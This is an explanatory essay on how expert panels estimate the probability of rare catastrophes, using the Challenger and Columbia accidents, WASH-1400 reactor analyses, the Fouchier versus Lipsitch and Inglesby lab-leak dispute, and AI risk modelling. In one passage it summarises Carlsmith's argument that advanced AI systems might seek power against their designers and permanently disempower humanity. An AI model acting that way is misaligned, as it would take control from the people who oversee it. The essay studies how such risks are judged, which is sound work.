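# How expert groups can judge rare, catastrophic risks from new technologies

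## Rare catastrophes, new technologies and the need for group judgement

Governments, companies and laboratories sometimes have to decide whether to go ahead with a technology that has a small or unknown chance of doing enormous harm. They usually have no record of past disasters from which to calculate that chance, so they ask a group of experts to judge it. Nuclear reactors, particle colliders, pathogen research, synthetic biology and advanced AI all raise this problem. The methods for dealing with it come from engineering, statistics, psychology and philosophy, and they are less settled than a reader would think from the precise figures in official documents.

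The Space Shuttle is a good first case because it eventually flew often enough to check the estimates of its risk. NASA, the US space agency, operated it from 1981 to 2011. In January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch and its crew of seven died. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Harry Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, gives the final count as 133 successful missions and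 two failures, or about one loss in 68 flights.

Some engineers also gave very low estimates of the risk, so the usual story of honest engineers and deluded managers is a bit too kind to the engineers. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance of failure for the main engines alone. Management gave 1 in 100,000, and engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, gave 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center gave 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA gave 1 or 2 in 100. The two lowest estimates came from the parties with the most to lose from a high one, though four estimates are a small sample.

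Even 1 in 100 for the whole vehicle was probably too low. A reconstruction by NASA analyst Teri Hamlin applies the Shuttle's final risk model, which includes the lessons of both accidents, to its earlier flights, and puts the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) draw on this reconstruction in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, and estimate that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would still have underestimated the risk about fivefold.

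### How the estimates moved through NASA

NASA assumed the low figures rather than deriving them from data. According to Jones, NASA needed a safety study because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. The study found that solid-fuel boosters like the Shuttle's had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA then "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Officials argued that the record covered uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

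NASA had some reason to distrust such calculations. During the Apollo programme, an internal analysis put the chance of success below 5 percent, and the NASA administrator, fearing the damage such numbers could do, stopped the analysis. After Apollo succeeded, managers concluded that failure calculations were too pessimistic and that careful design was what mattered.

Warnings also failed to reach senior officials. Challenger failed at a booster joint, where hot gas escaped past rubber seals called O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, found that NASA had placed a formal constraint on further launches after seal damage in 1985, and that the booster project manager had waived it six times in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. On the afternoon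 before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the booster contractor, raised their fears about cold weather in a conference call. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager on the call, understood that they were recommending a delay. Stanley Reinartz, another Marshall manager, understood that they had some questions that needed looking into, and he decided not to tell his superiors.

Seventeen years later, much the same thing happened with Columbia after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) observed that information gets "rolled-up" and simplified as it moves up a hierarchy. The title of the engineers' key slide was about the conservatism of their test data. Their estimate that the foam was 640 times larger than anything in those data appeared only at the bottom. A 40-minute briefing on the damage had shrunk to a three-minute item by the time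 it reached the managers in charge of the mission.

Feynman suggested that the managers expressed such confidence either to reassure the government that funded them or because they sincerely believed it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the accident Jones summarises, largely concluded that they were sincere. In her account, the managers followed the rules as they understood them, and the organisation's structure kept them from seeing how serious the seal problem was. This explanation is more worrying for anyone relying on an expert body, because a check for dishonesty would have found little.

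### Risk, probability and expected loss

In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) lists four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, the event's probability, and its expected loss. It is safest to use the word only for the event and to state the probability separately.

Probability has two meanings. As a frequency, it is the share of cases in which something happens. Feynman's appendix cites a count of nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. As a degree of belief, probability is how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sensible people use frequencies to constrain their beliefs, as Feynman did when he discussed the boosters. He reasoned that the failure rate might be 1 in 50 if the early failures of new designs were left out. With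 special care over parts and inspection it might fall below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

A single probability can reflect randomness, ignorance or both. Even someone who knew the Shuttle's true loss rate could not have said which flight would fail, because that was partly random. But nobody knew the rate, and more testing or a better understanding of the seals could have reduced that ignorance.

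Expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, summed over all outcomes. With seven people aboard, a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew means 0.07 expected deaths per flight, and a 1 in 100,000 chance means 0.00007. The measure is convenient because analysts can add and compare the results, but it hides some differences that people care about. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. The expected loss is one death in each case, but there are moral reasons for treating one as worse.

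This matters most for tail risks, which are improbable but extremely harmful outcomes. Hansson quotes a nuclear analyst who in 1985 described a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people, with a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. It contributed only about two per cent of the average health effects of reactor accidents, so it would hardly show in a table of expected losses.

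### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

All of this arithmetic starts from a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for dangers whose probability people can measure, and called the rest "uncertainty". Andy Stirling, in *Keep it complex* (2010), a critique of how governments use scientific advice, divides Knight's "uncertainty" into further categories. The grid in Stirling's *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise* has one axis for knowledge of outcomes and another for knowledge of how likely they are.

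| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Airline safety and familiar diseases mostly fall under risk in this narrow sense. Hansson illustrates uncertainty and ignorance with an explorer about to enter an unmapped jungle. She knows it contains tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, which is uncertainty. It may also contain dangerous species that nobody has described, which is ignorance. Chemists were ignorant in this way about the apparently inert gases that turned out to damage the ozone layer.

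Ambiguity arises when experts disagree about what counts as a harm or which options to compare. Two competent committees can give opposite advice because one asked whether a technology is safe and the other asked whether it is worse than what we have now. Stirling's evidence is a set of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported little or no uncertainty, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and, taken together, could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

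Bayesians, who treat probability as degree of belief, dispute the grid. They hold that a person can always state a probability, and that only probabilities allow a coherent comparison between options with uncertain outcomes. *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, a paper on the governance of synthetic biology, contrasts this view with that of other theorists, who think there may sometimes be no firm basis for confidence in any particular value. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a person can state a probability without having a firm basis for confidence in it. NASA easily produced a number for its boosters, and the problem was that people relied on it.

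When several of these problems occur together, the situation is called deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Decisions under deep uncertainty require rules that do not rely on a single probability.

### Why new technologies are hard to judge

The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch, but that record gave NASA almost no help in choosing between a risk of 1 in 100 per flight and a risk of 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79 percent chance of happening at the higher risk and was almost certain at the lower one. Even at a risk of 1 in 12, it would happen about one time in eight. Managers nevertheless treated each safe return as evidence that the worn seals were acceptable. Feynman compared this reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in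 Russian roulette.

There is even less evidence about a technology that nobody has used yet. Hansson notes that engineers can take the failure rate of an airbag from accident statistics, but not if the design has changed significantly. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that most reactor types have no recorded accident frequency. Analysts can use an event tree to split a possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each one, but they can never be sure they have thought of every path. Hansson calls forgetting this the "tuxedo syndrome", in which risk analysts behave as if they were at a roulette table, where they could work out all the odds, when they are really at the edge of the jungle.

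Not every imaginable danger deserves serious attention. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against making polywater, a supposed new form of water that might convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist, but chemists might never have found that out if they had obeyed the warning. Hansson suggests some informal tests for when to take unknown dangers seriously: whether going ahead is clearly more uncertain than holding back, whether the technology is really new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it might upset a complex system, such as the atmosphere, that would not recover. These tests aid judgement but do not yield a probability.

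Waiting for better evidence can also make a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. Early on, society can still control a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. One reason, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, is that groups with an interest in the technology's survival have grown up around it.

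The Shuttle fits the pattern well, because it had no means of escape for the crew, and by the time two accidents had exposed the danger, this lack was a fixed feature of the design. The early half of the dilemma, the lack of knowledge, is less absolute. Genus and Stirling point out that people may know about a whole class of similar decisions before anyone understands the particular technology. NASA, for example, had a long record of solid rockets to consult. Collingridge advised keeping options open, for instance by preferring many small units to a few very large ones, so that mistakes stay easy to correct.

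### Why the judgement falls to a group

By 2003 NASA's list of critical items for the Shuttle tracked 5,396 hazards, and the onboard computers ran more than 250,000 lines of code. No engineer could have checked all of it. A specialist in turbine blades had to rely on someone else's report about the condition of the seals, and that person relied on whoever ran the tests. Philosophers call this way of forming beliefs from other people's reports testimony. A risk estimate for the whole vehicle depends on many such reports, and somebody has to put them together. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that no person or office in the programme's management had the job of assessing risk across the whole vehicle. For most new technologies the necessary knowledge is spread among even more people, because the danger depends on how people will behave as well as on how the equipment works.

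Social epistemology is the study of how groups and institutions form, share and test beliefs, and of when those beliefs deserve trust. For rare catastrophes, a further question is how an outsider who cannot redo the work can tell whether a group's belief deserves trust. Hansson imagines experts who report a 1 in 100 million chance that a medical micro-organism will mutate and become virulent. The official who receives the report may be willing to accept a risk of that size, but she needs to know how likely the experts are to be wrong, which their figure does not measure.

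Feynman's appendix partly answers the second question. He judged the work of the group that checked the Shuttle's flight software to be of the highest quality. A separate team tested each release as a suspicious customer would. The group treated any error found at that stage as serious and traced how it had arisen. With the boosters and engines, NASA instead loosened its standard for an acceptable fault whenever a fault appeared. These groups all worked for NASA under the same pressure to launch, and a visitor with no expertise in software or seals could have noticed the difference in how they treated their own mistakes. But Feynman had access to records and engineers through the commission, whereas a minister or a member of the public usually sees only the summary.

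## Defining the catastrophe and the steps that lead to it

When a minister asks for the chance of a laboratory-made pandemic, experts first need to know how many deaths would count, by what date, whether a stolen virus counts as well as an escaped one, and whether to assume that present safety rules stay in force. If nobody settles these points at the start, each expert will settle them privately, and the group will argue over answers to different questions.

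### Wording the question

Changing the threshold of harm can change an estimate a hundredfold. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* summarises an informal survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes in Oxford. The median participant gave a 5 percent chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100, and a 0.05 percent chance that one would wipe out humanity. For engineered pandemics, the figures were 10 percent and 2 percent. By these estimates, natural pandemics were half as likely as engineered ones to kill more than a billion people, but only one-fortieth as likely to wipe out humanity. These were conference opinions, so the exact values are not reliable. Still, a newspaper could easily report "5 percent" and "0.05 percent" as a disagreement between two experts when the same person might hold both views.

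The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 3 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next 100 years. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. His figure is close to the survey's 2 percent, but the two estimates cover different outcomes and periods.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. In 2012 the biochemist Lynn Klotz and a co-author assumed a 0.3 percent chance per year that a dangerous virus escapes from any one laboratory, and counted at least 42 laboratories working with such viruses. Rozell explains in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015) that this gives an 80 percent chance of at least one escape in 13 years. Both figures express the same belief, though the first sounds negligible and the second alarming. Neither is the chance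 of a pandemic, since most escapes might die out before causing one. Rozell found that people on both sides of the argument over this research used such different units (escapes, risk per laboratory, risk per worker) that comparing their estimates was nearly impossible.

The estimated risk also depends on which causes are counted. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, analysed the risks of this research for the US government in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from that analysis a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that an accident in a US laboratory starts a global pandemic. Including deliberate misuse roughly doubles the figure. Including other countries then quadruples it, assuming that a quarter of the work happens in the United States. With both included, the estimate is eight times as high, at 0.016 to 0.8 percent per year.

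The policy assumed in a risk estimate is the easiest detail to leave unstated. Suppose an expert thinks a technology carries a 10 percent risk if governments do nothing, but sees a 60 percent chance that they will act and cut the risk to 1 percent. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1, or 4.6 percent. A government deciding whether to act needs the separate estimates of 10 percent without action and 1 percent with it. If it receives only the 4.6 percent figure, it may decide that the danger is modest and do nothing, even though she calculated that figure partly by assuming that governments would probably act.

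To make the question usable, the minister might ask how likely it is, assuming current safety and funding rules stay in place, that before the end of 2035 an accidental infection in a laboratory anywhere in the world starts an influenza pandemic that kills at least a million people. Experts' answers can still differ by a factor of a thousand, but they will all be estimating the probability of the same event.

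### Event trees and fault trees

Splitting a catastrophe into steps helps because some of the steps have happened before, or somebody can at least test them.

An event tree runs forward from an initial fault and branches wherever a safeguard either works or fails. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities along it, as long as each one assumes that everything before it has already happened:

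P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The conditions are easy to forget. A backup generator that nearly always starts in monthly tests may be much less reliable during a storm that has brought down the power lines.

A hypothetical nuclear plant needs electricity to keep its core cool. Each year it has a 1 in 10 chance of losing its outside supply for dangerously long. It has two backup generators, and each fails 1 percent of the time. If both fail, there is a 1 in 5 chance that nobody restores power before the core melts. If the core melts, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, also fails and releases radioactivity.

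The figure for the generators comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The causes are joined by gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst can add the probabilities if they are small. At an AND gate, all the causes have to be present, so she multiplies the probabilities. If each generator has a mechanical fault 0.8 percent of the time and contaminated fuel 0.2 percent of the time, its chance of failing is 1 percent. If the two generators have separate fuel supplies, the chance that both fail is 1 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 10,000.

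Now suppose both generators draw on the same tank. A bad delivery, which happens 0.2 percent of the time, stops both. Including the small chance of two separate mechanical faults, both generators fail about 1 time in 480.

| Step | Chance with separate tanks | Running product | Chance with a shared tank | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails during the year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
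| Both generators fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Nobody restores power in time and the core melts | 1 in 5 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 24,000 |
| The containment building fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 240,000 |

The risk has gone up about twentyfold, although each generator is as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a third generator on the same tank would reduce the risk of a total loss of backup power by only about 3 percent. If failures were independent, it would make that loss 100 times less likely.

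### The Reactor Safety Study and the reactors since

The first full analysis of this kind was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. They borrowed many methods from the Defense Department and from NASA, whose managers had lost faith in such calculations for crewed flight. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, which sponsored the work, wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

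By then, US commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, too short a record to rule out even a risk of 1 in 100 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team calculated a risk of about 1 in 20,000 and estimated that their probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way. They also put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year. Their comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident, to be consistent with the figures for fires and air crashes. This definition lowered the headline risk because it left out later cancers.

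The commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and a real advance on earlier ones. They could not tell whether the calculated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error.

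The reviewers had found that some of the study's mistakes overstated the risk and others understated it. Rasmussen's team had overstated it by giving operators no credit for improvising, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did in 1975 when a fire burned through the cables of several safety systems. But the fire was also a common-cause failure, and the reviewers thought the team had treated those inadequately. They also did not accept the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the total. They pointed out that nobody can prove that a tree is complete, and one of the seven reviewers, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted in its summary of the review that Rasmussen's staff had ignored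 or evaded some cogent criticism.

The nuclear industry did its own reviews of the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high. It agreed with Lewis that the margins of error were too narrow, and estimated that they were too narrow by a factor of 13.

Rasmussen's list of accident paths proved more useful than the probability calculated from it. In March 1979, six months after Lewis's group reported, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A routine disturbance led to a stuck valve and a small loss of coolant, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had named such disturbances, small coolant losses and human errors as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis's group had complained that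 regulators gave them too little priority.

Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011 bring the total to five severe melts in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about 1 in 4,000. That is five times Rasmussen's calculated rate of 1 in 20,000 and at the edge of the study's stated uncertainty. But the comparison depends on which melts are counted. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study did not cover. The three Fukushima melts had a common cause, because the earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami then flooded the backup generators. If they count as one accident, the world rate falls to about 1 in 7,000. The United States has had one melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the calculated rate was exactly right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about one in five. Half a century of operation is therefore consistent with a true US rate several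 times higher than the calculated one, or with a calculation that was about right. It gives little support to the claim that the study was 12 times too pessimistic.

### How two estimates came to differ by a factor of 40 million

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. The US government later paused funding for such work. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby supported the pause with a calculation.

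In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) began with US records of four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at high-containment laboratories, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would set off worldwide spread. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year. Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion in 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected.

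That makes 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths if a pandemic happens, and an expected 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the lower death toll from 2 million to 20 million. Rozell's review, published five months later, repeats the old range.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same records and concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to other people far less than once in 33 billion years. He gave his figures per worker, and ten people had access to the laboratory. When both estimates are calculated on the same basis, his probability is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and the source of the difference can be traced exactly.

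| Fouchier's change | Reason | Lowers the risk by about |
|---|---|---|
| Lower starting rate of infection | None of the recorded infections involved a virus; he also counts per worker | 14 times |
| Better containment | Sealed cabinets, experienced staff, working in pairs | 10 times |
| Vaccination | 65 percent effective | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 80 percent effective | 5 times |
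| Less virus shed | An infected worker would be vaccinated and on drugs | 100 times |
| Quarantine | About one contact instead of 100 | 100 times |
| Weaker spread in people | The virus had adapted to ferrets | 2 times |

Fouchier also thought the assumed death tolls were unrealistic. Doctors miss mild cases of H5N1, so the true death rate must be lower than 60 percent, and ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died. But he offered no alternative death toll, so his estimate differs numerically from Lipsitch and Inglesby's only in the probability. Even with their death tolls, his chain gives at most about 0.05 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

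The estimates differ by a factor of 40 million. The containment factor of 10 and the two factors of 100 multiply to 100,000, and without those three round numbers the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. That is still a large gap, but better accident records might close it.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every row of the table. They called the factor of 10 and the quarantine factor arbitrary. Based on clinical data, they thought drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, because many of the laboratory workers in the historical records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment.

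Their statistical objection applies to any accident that has not happened yet. Fouchier had treated zero infections in 70,000 worker-years as a rate of less than 1 in 70,000. But if the true rate were 3 in 70,000, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none. The usual rule is that if there are zero events in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper limit is 3/*n*. Fouchier had also removed bacterial infections from the count while keeping the bacteriology laboratories in the total. Records from a US government institute, which logged the hours people actually worked, gave about one infection per 100 full-time worker-years, more than 600 times Fouchier's starting figure.

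The most serious objection is that a single mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. Drugs and quarantine work only if somebody notices the exposure, and the special precautions protect only people in the laboratory that takes them. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. An accident like that bypasses the cabinets, the drugs and the quarantine.

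Suppose that one infection in ten happens outside the prepared laboratory or goes unnoticed. This is plausible, since a published model of such escapes put the chance of an infection going undetected at 5 to 15 percent. Then the average chance of onward spread cannot fall much below a tenth of its unprotected value, however good the precautions are in the other nine cases. Fouchier's two factors of 100 had cut it to a ten-thousandth, so this correction raises his answer about a thousandfold.

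In his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier accepted that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the strains used in such experiments, and that no biosafety measure could stop someone from deliberately removing a virus. He argued that the CDC accidents were not relevant because nobody was infected and the laboratories were unlike his.

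Fouchier had a point about relevance, because the two sides were partly estimating different things. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk from a typical US high-containment laboratory doing this work, and Fouchier the risk from one unusually well-equipped building in Rotterdam. A funding agency that sets rules for every laboratory needs something closer to the first estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby also admitted that their figures could be too high for several reasons, including better containment and the chance that a virus spreading between ferrets would not spread between people.

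Gryphon produced a third estimate. According to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*, Gryphon estimated that an infection would occur in a US influenza or coronavirus laboratory every 3 to 8.5 years, with a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a global pandemic. That chance is about a twelfth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure for the same step, but more than 100 times Fouchier's highest. Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the analysis, told Undark that estimating the absolute risk was a bad idea because data on human error were so sparse. He had more confidence in the comparisons between kinds of experiment. Lewis's group had also been wary of absolute figures where data were sparse.

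Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is cruder than Fouchier's but probably more accurate. It has fewer steps, and they gave the widest range to the step that nobody could measure. Each of Fouchier's extra steps added detail about his building but required another assumption, and he multiplied the steps' probabilities as if failures at each step were independent.

### Dependent steps and missing routes

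The same problems appear in arguments that have no laboratory records behind them. The best-known example for AI is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which splits the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. It gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
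|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities | 65 percent |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80 percent |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but which still look worth using | 40 percent |
| Some of these systems do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent |
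| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

The product is about 5 percent, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the premises differed much more. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at about 1 in 5 million, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, arrived at more than 75 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but multiplication magnifies it. If two people differ by a factor of two on each of six premises, their final estimates differ by a factor of 64.

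Long chains of premises can also make the final estimate too low when forecasters avoid extreme numbers. With six premises, someone who never goes above 80 percent for any of them cannot get an answer above 26 percent, whatever the evidence. If the right figure for each premise were 95 percent, the correct answer would be 74 percent. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Treating the premises as independent makes matters worse. For example, three steps might all depend on whether AI systems turn out to be hard to control, with each step having a 90 percent chance if they do and a 10 percent chance if they don't. Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely will give each step 50 percent, and multiplying those gives 12.5 percent. The correct chance of all three happening is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5 percent. Carlsmith avoids this error in principle by making each premise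 conditional on the earlier ones, but a reviewer has to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, and can easily fall back on how likely the step seems today. The error can also make the estimate too high, because a trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting, which would make the next step less likely than it looks on its own.

A chain of steps can be calculated correctly and still leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's chain covers AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes. It leaves out people who use AI to seize power or start a war, so his 5 percent covers only part of the existential risk from AI. Five independent routes with a 2 percent chance each give a 9.6 percent chance that at least one of them happens. But analysts who add up overlapping scenarios will count some of the risk twice, so a longer list does not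 always make the total more accurate.

### From AI test results to estimates of harm

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, for example with a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) made up of hacking problems. A high score is worrying, but it doesn't show how many attacks to expect or how much damage they would do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, and that most published work only measures these inputs.

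Several of the same researchers, at SaferAI, have tried to build the rest of the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. It breaks each scenario down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes a year, the chance that every stage of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score.

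In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups each make two attempts a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and cause $10 million of damage per success, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If an AI model lets each group make four attempts and succeed 10 percent of the time, the expected damage rises to $400 million. Either change alone would only double the damage to $200 million, so a test that measured just one of them would miss half of the total.

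Murray and colleagues ask for ranges instead of single values. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damages, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The result can support a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90 percent confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". A regulator could compare that with a limit set in advance. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours.

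The weakest step is inferring real-world harm from a test score. Touzet and colleagues say that a validated mapping from laboratory tests to real-world risk has yet to be developed, so for now experts rely on judgement. Few people know both AI and, for example, biological weapons, so Murray and colleagues are also trying out language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. Touzet and colleagues add that published attempts to quantify risk tend to neglect the dependence between steps, the same fault that Lewis's group found in 1978.

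After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) listed unsolved questions in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They think the nuclear method transfers poorly to AI because it assumes that analysts can name the ways a system might fail before it does. That is roughly true of a reactor but much less true of an AI system that can attempt almost any task in almost any setting. One alternative they discuss is the Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which others and lets analysts update all of them when new evidence arrives. It handles dependence properly but needs many more conditional probabilities, which experts find hard to supply. Jackson and colleagues leave open how many scenarios are enough to cover the danger, how detailed each should be, and who should build and check the models.

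They also do not explain how anyone would find out that a model was wrong. Murray and colleagues say that there is little data so far on harm traceable to AI, which makes their models hard to test. Models of cyberattacks are the easiest to test because attacks happen constantly. If a model predicts ten times more damage and losses stay flat, the error will soon be clear. For biological weapons, the main evidence is the lack of attacks in recent years, which only sets an upper limit on the risk, as an accident-free record does for a reactor or a laboratory.

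## Allowing for error in the risk assessment itself

Fouchier calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to other people far less often than once in 33 billion years. The chance that he had made a serious mistake in the calculation was much higher. The same is true of almost any tiny probability that experts derive from a chain of reasoning. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out how readers should allow for such mistakes.

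Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe all things considered:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The symbol ¬A stands for argument failure, the case in which the assessment rests on a wrong theory, an inadequate model or a faulty calculation.

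Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader guesses that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. Adding the report's one in a billion barely changes this, so her estimate is about a thousand times higher than the report's. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

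The correction hardly matters when the stated risk is 10 percent. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the overall probability is between 9.99 percent, if a flaw would mean no danger at all, and 10.09 percent, if it would mean certain disaster. Carlsmith's estimates for AI are of this size. The chance of a flaw in his six-step argument about the future is far higher than 1 in 1,000, but the correction could either raise or lower his estimates. If the argument behind a 10 percent estimate has an even chance of being flawed, the overall probability could be anywhere from 5 to 55 percent.

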